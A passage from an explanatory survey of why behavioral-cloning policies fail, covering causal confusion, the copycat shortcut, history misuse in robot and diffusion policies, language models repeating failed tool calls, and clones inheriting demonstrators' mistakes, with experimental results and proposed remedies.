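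All the clones reached a held-out error near zero. The ordinary clones approached the demonstrator's score as the number of demonstrations grew. The clones that could see the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to do as well or never did as well with any number the researchers tried. In Pong, the clone with the symbol had a lower held-out error than the ordinary clone but scored lower when it played. An engineer who chose between the two on held-out traces would have picked the worse player. The symbol helps on those traces because a player's successive moves are often alike. When the clone plays, the symbol shows the clone's own last move, right or wrong. (Driving systems that receive their own recent history can develop the same habit, which is the copycat shortcut.)

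Because the researchers planted the nuisance variable themselves, these results show what a clone does with a strong misleading cue, not how often ordinary observations contain one. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2021) describes such a cue in ordinary observations, the unaltered images of Pong, which include the score at the top of the screen. Clones trained on these images played badly when the score was covered, although a player doesn't need it to hit the ball. Clones trained with the score covered played well whether or not it was visible.

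### Finding the inputs that matter

Standard algorithms for analysing the traces can fail to identify the nuisance variables. For a graph of this kind, they would check whether an input still carries information about the action once the previous step is known. In MountainCar, the car's position and speed are real causes of the demonstrator's action, and the previous action is a nuisance variable. Taken alone, the two causes carry 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about the next action, and the nuisance variable carries 0.65. Given the previous step, all three drop below 0.03 bits, so by this test, none of them appears to matter. This happens because the simulator computes the car's position and speed exactly from the previous step, so they can't add any information to it. Many real tasks also have inputs that the previous step fully determines, such as a goal that stays the same throughout.

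The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose therefore has two stages, and only the first uses the traces alone.

The first stage trains a policy for every possible set of causes. Each of the observation's n parts either is or isn't a cause of the action, so there are 2^n candidate graphs, each represented by a string G of n ones and zeros. Training a separate network for each candidate would be infeasible for large n, so a single network covers them all. At each training step, the program picks a G at random, sets the inputs marked 0 to zero, and trains the network to predict the demonstrator's action from the rest. The network also receives G, which distinguishes a hidden input from one whose value happens to be zero. After training, the engineers can choose any G and get a clone that uses only the inputs marked 1.

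The second stage chooses among the candidates in one of two ways. If the demonstrator is available, the engineers let the network act with randomly chosen Gs and save the situations it reaches. They then ask the demonstrator what he would do in the situations where the candidates disagree most. The candidates that best match his answers score highest. In the accounts office, the most useful question would be about a bad invoice with a "processed" banner, because clones that read the invoice would hold it and clones that read the banner would pay it.

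If nobody can answer questions, the engineers can let the candidates do the task and record the total reward for each attempt. This requires scoring the finished task but not judging individual steps.

Neither approach can test every candidate graph. MountainCar with the extra input has only 8, but 30 inputs give about a billion. The method therefore assumes that a graph's score is roughly the sum of separate contributions from the inputs it uses. With n inputs, there are then only about n numbers to estimate, which takes a modest number of attempts. The final clone keeps the inputs whose contributions are positive.

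On MountainCar and Hopper, choosing by trial closed most of the gap to the ordinary clones within tens of attempts, and the search found the correct graph. Choosing by questions closed part of the gap with far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar scores. Choosing by questions didn't work on the Atari games, and the researchers think this is because agreeing with the demonstrator is an imperfect stand-in for scoring points. Choosing by trial did work on the games. In Pong and UpNDown, it made the confused clones perform as well as clones that used the same compressed images but never saw the symbol.

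The method switches whole inputs on or off, so each input has to correspond to a separate feature of the scene. A single pixel doesn't, so for the games the researchers first trained another network to summarize each image in 30 or 50 numbers. This compression reduced performance somewhat even when there was no causal confusion. They also tested the method with causes and nuisances mixed together, by rotating MountainCar's three inputs so that each became a mixture of all three. The final score fell from −137 to −145 with trials and from −140 to −165 with questions.

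For an accounts office, the trials are the larger difficulty. Testing candidate clones on real invoices means paying some fraudulent ones to find out which clones approve them. The trials also require a score, and cloning was attractive partly because nobody had to define one. A reward function learned from the traces could supply a score, but it may depend on the same nuisance variables.

### Is it a causal problem at all?

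Spencer and colleagues reject the causal diagnosis. A confounder matters only if it makes p(a | x) differ from p(a | do(x)). In these experiments x is the complete observation, and the previous step is fully observed, so there is no hidden common cause. If the road is clear and the brake light is on, the driver will keep her foot off the brake whether her last action or a mechanic turned the light on. Cloning is therefore consistent, meaning that with unlimited data covering every situation and a model that can represent the demonstrator's rule, it learns that rule no matter how many nuisance variables are on the screen.

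On this view, the problem comes from limited data or a limited model. The clone rarely errs where the cue and the right action agree, which is nearly everywhere in the traces, but often errs where the two disagree. Its mistakes then produce the situations where they disagree. This is covariate shift, made worse by feedback between the clone's actions and its inputs.

The banner example shows how much depends on coverage. Suppose the clerk approves 2% of the bad invoices on the first screen, then catches them on the second. Among 1,000 invoices there will be about one bad invoice with a banner, which may be too few for the clone to learn from. Among a million there will be about 1,000, and a flexible clone will learn to hold them. But if the clerk never slips, no number of traces will contain such an invoice. The recordings then can't be used to estimate p(hold | bad invoice with banner),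 and the result that cloning is consistent doesn't apply, because it requires full coverage.

Spencer and colleagues are right about the mathematics, and some of the experimental evidence supports them. Some of the confused clones caught up when they had more demonstrations, and Spencer and colleagues' reruns of reported cloning failures point the same way. But the mathematics assumes full coverage, and careful demonstrators leave gaps. The causal account is more useful in those cases because engineers can use it to identify which situations are missing. An engineer who suspects the banner knows to look for, or create, screens where the banner and the invoice disagree.

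The two sides therefore propose different remedies. Spencer and colleagues would use more data and a more flexible model where that is enough, reweight with a simulator where the traces cover the clone's situations, and question the demonstrator further only where the traces don't cover them. They object that the causal method also needs a demonstrator available to answer questions, though far fewer than DAgger needs. That is true of the version that relies on questions, but the version that relies on trials needs a score instead. In the invoice case with a perfectly careful clerk, both sides would end up showing him the same screen.

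Unlimited data would not fix the clone in two cases. In the first, which Spencer and colleagues concede, the confounder is missing from the recording. The second can arise from poor timing. If the recorder saves each screenshot just after the click, the banner is already visible in the image that training pairs with the decision to approve. The banner is then an effect of the action the clone has to predict, and more data of that kind only strengthens the clone's tendency to wait for the banner before approving.

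### Shortcuts in robot foundation models

Vision-language-action models are robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Engineers usually start from a large model that already handles images and text, then train it to copy demonstrations by people operating robots. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the starting model's general knowledge is enough for the robot to treat "red" as a colour. In a simulated coffee-making task, the robot has to grasp one of two objects, which some instructions name by position ("top" or "bottom") and others by colour ("red" or "blue"). The word "red" went with a downward reach in training, but in the test the red object was on top. The models had seen all the objects and locations before, so a failure could not be due to an unfamiliar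 movement.

GR00T-N1.6 grasped the right object every time when the instruction named a position, but only 5% of the time when it named a colour, where picking at random would have given 50%. A score that far below chance suggests a consistent wrong rule, and the researchers conclude that the model had linked the word "red" directly to moving down. A similar rule could also explain the perfect score on positions, because "bottom" always requires reaching down. Another model, Being-H0.5, mostly grasped the upper object, scoring 100% on "top" and 95% on "red" but 30% on "bottom" and 45% on "blue". A third, π0.5, was closer to chance and often stalled. On LIBERO, a standard simulated benchmark, the same three models succeed 97% to 99% of the time.

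A second task is even more like the brake-light example. The training demonstrations for packing a fast-food order always started with two burgers on the table, and the operator packed one before the fries. A single remaining burger therefore reliably meant that the fries came next. When the researchers started the task with only one burger, the models skipped it and went straight to the fries. In the demonstrations, the single burger was an effect of the operator's previous action, just as the lit bulb was an effect of braking.

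When several rules fit the traces equally well, which one a clone learns depends on the model's architecture and earlier training. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained several models on the same demonstrations of two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle. They then swapped the angles, so that the view suggested one task and the instruction named the other. With the largest difference in angle, π0 attempted the task that matched the view in 99% of trials and never completed the one it was told to do. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never followed the view, but it completed the instructed task only 10% of the time. Replacing the vision-language model inside SmolVLA made it follow the view more often. The replacement with the best general benchmark scores still produced a policy with a high rate of shortcuts, so general ability is a poor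 guide to which rule a model will learn.

The researchers designed all of these tests to separate a cue from the task, and the robots trained on narrow data, so the results don't measure how often a robot in a varied workplace would make such mistakes. They do show that a model can fail to learn the task and still score 97% on a benchmark in which cue and task always agree.

### Hiding the cue

One way to stop a clone from relying on a cue is to make the cue unreliable during training. Park and colleagues' method, OREO (object-aware regularization), does this for images without knowing in advance which object is the nuisance. A network first learns to group parts of the image that look alike, such as the paddles, the ball or the score. During cloning, the program hides whole groups at random so that the policy can't depend too heavily on any one of them. The method doesn't require asking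 an expert questions or running trials of the policy.

OREO raised the mean score on 27 Atari games with the previous action shown on screen from 73.2% with plain cloning to 105.6%, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player's score. The median rose only from 44.1% to 51.2%, so a few games account for much of the improvement. In Pong, the average score went from 3.2 to 14.2. In Asterix and Breakout, OREO did worse than plain cloning. This is a risk with any method that hides objects regardless of their role in the game, since it is as likely to hide the ball as the score.

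Searching for the right inputs can also work on richer images. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the two-stage search to a simulated robot that passes a cube from one arm to the other. Six irrelevant cubes lay in fixed positions throughout training. When the researchers removed them, the ordinary clone's success rate fell from 89% to 23%, while the clone with the search succeeded 82% of the time. They also argue that the inputs don't need to be cleanly separated. But their image features have 153,600 components, so the search can cover only a tiny part of the possible graphs, and it still relies on scored attempts at the task.

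For models that take instructions, Gerigk and colleagues use a method they call task scrubbing. During training, a small extra network is trained to predict the task from the image features alone, while the image-processing part of the model is trained to make that prediction harder. This keeps the image features changing, so the instruction becomes a steadier signal of the task. With the camera angles swapped, π0's success rate rose from 0% to 48%, and it no longer chose the task by the view at all. On a real robot, one version of SmolVLA went from 0% to 100% on a test in which both the cup's colour and the background pointed to the wrong task. Scrubbing was less reliable with π0.5. It failed in one of three training runs, and average success under the familiar camera angles fell from 66% to 45%.

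These gains depend on tuning the strength of the scrubbing for each model, and the researchers did this partly by looking at success on the swapped tests. Engineers who already have such tests know which cue to worry about. Nobody yet has a reliable way to set the strength using only ordinary data.

A related approach trains the policy to predict what will happen next in the task, in a form that leaves out the camera angle, lighting and background. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), this raised success with swapped camera views from 0 to 58% and lowered a measure of how often the robot did the wrong task from 0.73 to 0.05. On a broader set of visual disturbances, the method averaged 69.1%, compared with 57.7% for the best existing model. Without disturbances, it scored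 81.6%, compared with 95.3% for the same existing model, so making the policy more robust may have lowered its ordinary performance.

### Varying the data

The other approach is to change the recordings so that the cue no longer accompanies the action. Chen and colleagues tried this by varying the number, position and colour of the irrelevant cubes during training. The success rate in the empty test scene was only 34% when every training scene contained six extra cubes, but it reached 91%, better than with their own search, when each scene was equally likely to contain any number from one to six. Variation helps most if it includes scenes close to those the robot will meet, which requires a good guess about what those will be.

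More demonstrations of the same kind don't provide such variation. *PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) explains that if every new demonstration preserves the old correlation, the shortcut and the intended rule still lead to the same actions, so no amount of such data can distinguish them. The researchers edited distracting objects into the view of the robot's wrist camera wherever this left the correct movement unchanged, wrote more detailed instructions, and added pieces of random and failed movements, labelled with what the robot actually did.

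In 50 real-robot trials of picking up objects and placing them in containers, the three changes together raised success from 42% to 84%. Each change alone gave between 52% and 56%, which is hard to distinguish from no effect with so few trials. Adding noise or randomly dropping inputs gave 44%. In separate tests, an object near the wrist camera diverted the robot from its target in 20% of trials, down from 68%. The robot closed its gripper on nothing and lifted it anyway in 24%, down from 82%.

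Relabelling cannot, however, supply actions that were never recorded. If the gripper always closes successfully in the demonstrations and a lift always follows, someone has to record new examples of the robot opening its gripper and trying again, because no edit to the images or captions will produce them. In the accounts office, the engineers can paste the banner onto some of the held invoices and remove it from some of the approved ones. The clerk's decisions on the second screen will still be correct labels, because he ignores the banner there. But if he closes each invoice when he sees the banner, then the banner is a real cause at that step, and removing it would teach the clone to close invoices at the wrong time. The engineers have to ask him which steps depend on the banner, because they can't tell from the traces.

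## The copycat shortcut, or repeating the previous action

The clerk can point to the "processed" banner as something on the screen that the clone should ignore. The misleading cue can also be his own last action, which is harder to point to because the clone infers it from how the screen has just changed. Suppose he is looking for one invoice in a supplier's long statement. He presses Page Down 30 times, sees the number he wants and clicks on it. A clone that receives the last two screens can detect that the page has just moved, and predicting "press Page Down again" is correct for 29 of the 31 steps without reading any invoice numbers. When the clone does the task itself, it scrolls past the right line to the end of the statement and keeps pressing Page Down.

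A clone takes the copycat shortcut when it repeats the demonstrator's previous action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, argue that this happens when the demonstrator's successive actions are strongly correlated and the clone can recover past actions from the observation history, meaning the earlier observations it receives along with the current one. The second condition is hard to avoid because a single observation often leaves out something the task requires. For example, one frame from a car's camera doesn't show how fast the car in front is moving. Adding earlier frames provides that information, but also reveals what the driver was just doing.

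### One green light in 100 steps

Their example is a car that waits at a red light and drives off when the light turns green. Suppose the trace has 100 steps, and the driver brakes for the first 60 and presses the throttle for the other 40. A policy that brakes at the first step and then always repeats the driver's previous action predicts 99 of the 100 steps correctly. Its only error is at step 61, when the light has changed. When the policy drives the car itself, the previous action is its own, so it keeps braking and never drives off.

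The sum that training maximizes can be higher for this policy than for a better one. On this trace, a copycat that gives probability 0.99 to repeating the last action scores about −5.6, while a policy that responds to the light and gives 0.9 to the right action at every step scores about −10.5. If the copycat chooses its actions at random according to its probabilities, it moves off after 100 steps on average, whatever colour the light is.

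Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021) turn this into a rough rule in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*. They call a step a change point if the demonstrator's past actions alone predict it badly. Training tends to produce the copycat when the share of change points in the traces is smaller than the error rate of the policy that would do the task best. In the example the share is 1%, so a policy that misreads the light in 3% of the frames has a higher error rate than the copycat. The shortcut is therefore more likely when the demonstrator rarely changes what he is doing, and when the observations are hard to interpret, as camera images are.

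The paper acknowledges that this argument isn't rigorous, because some third policy may outperform both. "Repeat the last action unless the light has just changed" makes no errors on this trace, and a flexible clone trained on enough traces could learn it. But even that policy is fragile, because if it misses the moment the light turns green, it stays stopped for the whole green light.

### Driving with and without a history

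De Haan and colleagues reproduce a result by Wang and colleagues, who trained two clones with the same architecture to drive in the video game GTA V. Both received overhead images, and one also received the car's recent positions. On held-out traces, the clone with the history did better, with a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989. Perplexity is an error measure based on the probabilities that a model gives to the recorded actions, so lower is better. When the clones drove, however, the one with the history covered a distance of 144.92 against 268.95 for the other, needed 2.94 interventions against 1.30, and had 6.49 collisions against 3.38.

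The copycat account predicts the reversal between the two tests, but the evidence has limits. The results varied a lot from run to run, with a spread of 1.79 around the 2.94 interventions and 0.78 around the 1.30. The experiment also doesn't identify what in the history caused the problem. Wang and colleagues had already disturbed the expert's driving during training, an approach similar to DAgger, which suggests that a few examples of recovery are not enough to prevent the problem.

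A more recent driving experiment kept the history fixed and changed the destination. In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) tested MTR, a planner that predicts several possible paths for a car from a map and one second of movement. In simulations based on real traffic, MTR came within two metres of the original destination in 51% of cases. When the researchers gave the same scenes other reachable destinations, such as a left turn where the recorded driver went straight, the figure fell to 21%. They note that this comparison is unfair because MTR follows the path it predicts is most likely, regardless of the destination. When it took the predicted path that ended nearest the destination, it succeeded in 31% of cases.

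The remaining gap could come from extrapolating the car's past movement, or from the new routes being harder or rarer in the training data. Adding reinforcement learning, in which the system learns from scored attempts, raised completion to 50%, but it also increased how often the car left the road, from 9% of cases to 27%.

### A test for copying

Wen and colleagues looked for copying directly by measuring how predictable a policy's actions are. They trained a small network to predict each action from only the previous nine actions, once on the demonstrator's runs and once on the clone's. If the clone has learned to repeat its previous action, its actions should be easier to predict this way than the demonstrator's.

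They applied the test to six simulated control tasks in which the clone received a robot's joint positions at the last two steps but not the joint speeds. The demonstrators were AI systems with full information. In all six tasks, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the demonstrator's. The predictor's error on the clone was about a third of its error on the demonstrator for HalfCheetah, an eighth for Hopper, and less than a thirtieth for Humanoid. One Walker2d clone fell over because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent. Some HalfCheetah clones never started to move, like the car at the light.

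A lower error does not prove copying, because training on squared error averages out random variation in the demonstrator's actions, which makes any clone somewhat more regular. But the clones also tended to earn a smaller share of the demonstrator's reward on the tasks where their actions were unusually predictable. This pattern is based on only six tasks, but it is consistent with copying.

The same experiments show that a history can help even when the clone misuses it. In five of the six tasks, the plain clone scored higher with two frames than with one, because two positions are enough to estimate a speed. Engineers who remove the history to prevent the copycat shortcut lose that information about speed.

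### Removing only the surplus information

Wen and colleagues' remedy keeps the history but limits what the clone can extract from it. The network's encoder turns the two frames into a short numerical summary, and a second part predicts the next action from that summary. A third part, the adversary, is trained to predict the demonstrator's previous action from the same summary. Training adjusts the encoder so that the second part predicts well and the adversary predicts badly.

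If the adversary received only the summary, the encoder would have to erase everything about the previous action. That would also erase most of what predicts the next action, since the two are usually the same. The adversary therefore also receives the correct next action. Formally, the encoder is trained to maximize

H(previous action | summary, next action)

where H is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the previous action for someone who knows the summary and the next action. In the traffic-light trace, the next action is nearly always enough to infer the previous one, so the encoder gains nothing by hiding it. The exception is step 61, where the previous action was braking and the next is throttle. There, a summary that reveals the braking helps the adversary and is penalized. To predict the throttle without revealing the brake, the encoder has to use the light.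 The full method also adds noise to the summary and charges a penalty for the information it carries, which discourages the encoder from passing on anything unnecessary.

The average total reward in each task was as follows:

| Task | Clone, one frame | Clone, two frames | Two frames with remedy | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
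| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |

The remedy improved every score, but it barely helped on Humanoid, where something else must be the main obstacle. Giving the adversary the next action mattered a great deal on Hopper, where the score without it was only 322. Without it, the remedy did slightly worse than the plain clone on Ant and HalfCheetah.

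On Hopper, the adversary without the added noise raised the clone's held-out error more than tenfold, from 0.00089 to 0.0095, but also raised its reward from 293 to 683. The clone with the lower held-out error again performed worse.

The method worked on joint positions, but Wen and colleagues found no significant gain when the clone had to learn from images. Their 2021 paper offers a simpler remedy for that case. A small network first learns to predict the demonstrator's actions from his past actions alone. The steps it gets wrong are probably change points, so the method gives them more weight when training the clone. If the switch at the traffic light counts 20 times, the copycat's error on the trace rises from 1% to about 17%, and a policy that reads the light imperfectly can beat it. Wen and colleagues report that this worked better than earlier remedies on three image-based control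 tasks. It also let clones make good use of history in CARLA, a driving simulator where cloned cars were known to stop and never start again. But a slip also looks like a change point, so if the clerk clicks on the wrong window halfway through a statement, the method gives extra weight to the wrong click.

### Diffusion policies have the opposite fault

The clones in those experiments were regression policies, which output one best guess for each action. Many robots now use diffusion policies, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until an action is left. A diffusion policy can represent several distinct ways of doing a task, where a regression policy would average them. Diffusion policies also usually predict a chunk of future actions at once.

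In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran a version of the predictability test on regression and diffusion policies in three simulated robot tasks, using only the previous action as the predictor's input. They divided the predictor's error on the demonstrator by its error on the policy, so a ratio above 1 suggests copying. Regression policies had ratios above 1, as expected from the 2020 paper. Diffusion policies had ratios of roughly 0.01 to 0.1, meaning their actions depended too little on the previous action.

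A policy can fail in that way if it keeps switching between approaches, for example reaching for a handle from the left one moment and the right the next. Torne and colleagues' remedy is nearly the opposite of the adversary. They train the policy to reproduce its past actions along with the future ones, so it has to retain information about the past ones. This brought the ratio close to the demonstrator's. Success rose from below 30% to nearly 100% in two simulated tasks that require memory. On four real-robot tasks, success averaged 70%, compared with 15% for a policy without a history.

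Both remedies can be right, because the demonstrator's actions depend to some degree on past actions, and a clone's actions can depend on them too much or too little. The adversary reduced this dependence too far in two of the six control tasks, Reacher and Walker2d, where the repaired clone's actions became harder to predict than the demonstrator's. But a low ratio does not show that a diffusion policy avoids relying on misleading cues, because random jitter also lowers the ratio, and a jittery policy can still rely on some other accidental feature of the history.

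Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, found this misuse of history in a simulated task where a robot must enter a fixed seven-digit password on buttons that change places between attempts. They tested how well the policy's internal features encoded the number of buttons pressed so far. This readout was worse on the policy's own runs than on demonstrations, by a factor of 7.2 with chunks of 10 actions and 2.9 with chunks of 50. Longer chunks therefore reduced the misuse of history but did not eliminate it.

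The benefit came mostly from predicting the longer chunk, since a policy trained on 50 actions did much better than one trained on 10 even when both carried out only 10 at a time. This differs from the benefit Zhang and colleagues proved for stable systems, which depends on carrying the actions out. A plausible explanation is that the last movement is little help in predicting which button the robot should press 50 steps later, while the number already pressed helps a lot. Longer chunks would help less at a traffic light, because the driver's future actions depend on a change nobody can predict.

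Mark and colleagues blame poor coverage, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length and demonstrations can include only a tiny part of them. To test this, they trained a policy to predict the number of buttons pressed as an extra task, with the correct answers supplied. Its accuracy on unseen demonstrations improved, but on its own runs, accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and its success rate fell from 56% to 19%. Supplying the correct answers didn't help because the network learned to compute them in a way that worked only for histories like the demonstrator's.

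On four real-robot tasks, clones with a full history succeeded 12.8% of the time, compared with 14.4% for clones with only the current view. In a task of moving two handfuls of marshmallows into a bowl, the clone with the history sometimes closed its gripper without picking up any marshmallows, then moved to the bowl and opened the gripper there. This is still copycat behavior in a broad sense, although the clone repeats a sequence of actions and not just the last one. In the researchers' own method, a separate vision-language model picks out a few key frames from the past, such as the moment a drawer opened, and the policy receives them along with the current view. This method succeeded 53.6% of the time, compared with 31.8% for their version of Torne and colleagues' method.

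A larger study from the same year gives reason to doubt that long histories are so harmful. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained nearly 200 policies on different tasks, amounts of data and architectures. With a suitable architecture and the usual number of demonstrations, policies with long histories did well on many tasks without any special remedy. They succeeded on a version of the marshmallow task with 100 demonstrations, though on different hardware.

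They also argue that Torne and colleagues compared their method with a weak architecture, and that some of the gain came from freezing the image-processing part of the network, which Torne and colleagues treated as a way to save computation. Mark and colleagues found that freezing does harm, so its contribution to the gain is unsettled. Most of the success rates in Agarwal and colleagues' study come from a single training run each, so luck may have affected them.

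When data were scarce, the same warning sign as before still appeared. With one architecture and 50 demonstrations of a task in which a robot fits a square piece onto a peg, longer histories lowered the error on held-out demonstrations but also lowered the success rate. In another memory task, when policies with long histories managed the physical movements, they usually remembered where the object belonged, and they failed mostly because they didn't push it properly. Agarwal and colleagues interpret these results as overfitting followed by covariate shift, and note that nobody has yet rigorously tested whether causal confusion explains the failures of diffusion policies.

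The original diagnosis holds only in part for current robot policies. Giving a clone a history can still improve its predictions while making it worse at the task, especially with few demonstrations. Copying the last action is a well-supported explanation for this failure in regression policies, but not in diffusion policies in general. Poor coverage of possible histories explains more of the evidence and also explains why more data helps. On one of Mark and colleagues' real-robot tasks, the plain clone with a history caught up with their key-frame method once it had enough demonstrations.

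### Language models that read their own mistakes

A language model working through a long task receives its earlier outputs as part of its input, so it doesn't even need to infer its past actions. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether earlier mistakes in that record cause later ones. They gave models a dictionary of common words, each with a number. At each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best of them, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

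The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen proportion of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when all the earlier answers were correct, so the length of the history alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the proportion of errors rose. Because the researchers controlled the errors, this further drop is evidence that earlier errors reduced later accuracy, and not merely that hard problems produce errors both early and late. Larger models were affected at least as much as smaller ones. But Sinha and colleagues report that "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, were unaffected by earlier mistakes.

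This resembles the copycat shortcut without being the same thing. The running total changes at nearly every turn, so a model that repeated its last answer would fail at once. Sinha and colleagues suggest that models trained to predict likely text continue an error-filled record with more errors. In ordinary text that is a sound prediction, since a writer who has made several mistakes will probably make another. It becomes harmful when the model is the writer. (A related problem arises when an agent treats its own actions as evidence about facts that only the demonstrator knew.)

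Repeating a failed action is closer to the original problem. When an AI agent calls a software tool and the call fails, the surrounding program usually adds the call and the error message to the record and asks the model to continue. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured what this does to the probability of the same call. If C is the record before the attempt, a the failed call and e the error message, his measure is

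gain = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C, a, e)

A positive gain means that the record of the failure made the failed call less likely, as it should. The gain was negative on average for all six models tested, both in simulated tool calls and in program repair. Among four candidate actions, the probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

To find out why, he replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't reveal whether the call had worked. The text of the call alone accounted for 83% of the effect. In program repair, the error messages made the models slightly less likely to repeat the failed code, but this effect was much weaker than their tendency to repeat the text.

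The models had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger models or for models that reason before acting. He also created the failed calls himself by making small changes to correct ones. This allowed a fair comparison between models, but it doesn't show how often the models would make such mistakes on their own.

Both of the 2020 conditions apply here in some form, since text is full of repetition and the model can read its last action. The failure is also similar, because the model gives weight to its last action when it should respond to something new. But the habit has a different origin. A driving clone learns to repeat itself from one demonstrator who seldom changes pedals, while a language model learns a general tendency to copy by training on a vast range of text, and later training may strengthen or weaken that tendency. Neither Gumaan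 nor Sinha and colleagues compared a model with its demonstrators, as the predictability test does. That comparison would need records of how often people retry a failed call unchanged, which is sometimes the right thing to do.

The remedies are more alike than the causes. Telling the models not to repeat the call didn't reduce the effect. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because it put the model back in the situation that had produced the call. Replacing the call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. Like the adversary and the key frames, this keeps past information that is relevant to the present situation and discards the action itself. If an invoice agent types an account number with a digit missing and the form rejects it, the record should include the fact that the number was one digit short, but not the number itself.

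## Copying the demonstrator's mistakes

A clone that avoids every shortcut and learns exactly how the clerk works will also learn his mistakes. Those mistakes break the premise that the demonstrator's actions achieve what the overseer wants. The damage depends on the kind of mistake and on how the engineers turn the clone's probabilities into actions.

### Slips, errors, habits and mixtures

A scattered slip is a wrong action that the demonstrator probably wouldn't repeat if he saw the same screen again, such as clicking "print" when he meant "approve". A systematic error is a wrong action he repeats whenever a certain situation comes up, usually because he thinks it is right. For example, he may treat credit notes, which reduce what the company owes, as ordinary invoices and pay them. An inefficient habit, such as opening every supplier's file twice, reaches the right result by a longer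 route. Pooling traces from several people produces a mixture of demonstrators, who may differ in skill or only in how they work.

Whether something counts as a mistake depends on the overseer. If checking the supplier's file a second time sometimes catches a forged invoice, the manager may want the clone to keep doing it.

### What training does with each

Suppose that 100 of the recorded steps show practically the same screen, and the clerk clicked the right button 92 times and the wrong one 8 times. If the clone gives probability p to the right button, these steps contribute

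92 log p + 8 log(1 − p)

to the sum that training maximizes. The maximum is at p = 0.92, where the contribution is about −27.9. A policy with p = 0.99 would make fewer mistakes, but its contribution would be about −37.8, so training prefers the policy that has the clerk's own slip rate.

The engineers still have to decide how the clone picks an action. It can sample, drawing an action at random according to the probabilities, or it can always take the most likely action. A setting called the temperature, τ, covers the range between the two. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a temperature near 0 makes the clone take the most likely action almost every time. At a temperature of 0.4, an 8% slip rate falls to about 0.2%.

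| What the clerk does on similar screens | Clone that samples | Clone that takes the likeliest action |
|---|---|---|
| Slips 8% of the time | Slips 8% of the time | Never slips |
| Makes an error 60% of the time | Makes it 60% of the time | Always makes it |
| Always makes an error | Always makes it | Always makes it |
| Spot-checks 5% of invoices at random | Spot-checks 5% | Never spot-checks |

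Always choosing the most likely action therefore removes occasional mistakes, but it also repeats frequent mistakes every time and leaves out useful actions that are rare.

Both kinds of clone copy an inefficient habit, which takes extra time and can also make errors more likely. If the habit adds 20 steps to a 40-step invoice and the clone has an independent 1% chance of error at each step, its chance of finishing without an error falls from 67% to 55%.

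### How good demonstrations can combine into bad behaviour

Mixing demonstrations can cause failures even when every demonstrator is competent. Suppose the accounts program has an "approve" button at the top of the page and another at the bottom, and half of the clerks use each. A regression policy predicts the average of the two positions, so it will click in the middle of the page, where no clerk clicked.

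A policy that outputs probabilities can represent both buttons, but it can still combine the demonstrators badly over several steps. Suppose three clerks each check the supplier's bank details once per invoice, one at the start, one halfway through and one at the end. The clone sees only the current screen, which doesn't show whether anyone has checked the details. Only a third of the traces include the check at any one of these points, so a clone that always takes the most likely action never does it. A clone that samples its actions skips the check on (2/3)³ of the invoices, or about 30%, and sometimes does it twice.

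The engineers could fix this by giving the clone an input that identifies the clerk, then setting that input to one clerk for the whole invoice. They could also give the clone its earlier observations, but it might then learn the copycat shortcut.

### Clones of simulated annotators

Chandok and Park (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation*, tested how clones treat mistakes in traces like the clerk's, with a screenshot and a click at each step. They built nine synthetic tasks based on scientific image annotation, such as tracking cells as they divide. Programs simulated human annotators by exploring the image, placing markers and checking their work. In 10% to 30% of placements, depending on the task, the programs made a mistake and then clicked "undo".

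The main result about mistakes comes from one task, in which the annotator moves through the slices of a three-dimensional image and clicks on coloured dots in order. Mistakes made up 9.2% of placements in the training traces, but only 1.0% when the clone did the task itself. When the clone was shown recorded situations in which the annotator had just made a mistake, it predicted "undo" almost perfectly.

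Chandok and Park attribute the drop in mistakes to models' known tendency to under-represent rare classes. But they sampled the clone's actions at a temperature of 0.4, which by itself favours the likeliest action. If each screen offered just one right click and one wrong one, that temperature would reduce a 9.2% error rate to about 0.3%. This is only a rough guide, because real clicks can land on many different pixels, but the temperature could account for the whole drop. The paper doesn't report a run at temperature 1, which would help separate the two explanations.

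The low temperature can also explain the "undo" result. Mistaken placements are already unlikely, so a low temperature nearly eliminates them. After a mistake, "undo" remains almost certain at a low temperature because the simulated annotators always corrected themselves. Chandok and Park write that the model "chooses not to exercise" its ability to correct errors, but it may have few errors to correct.

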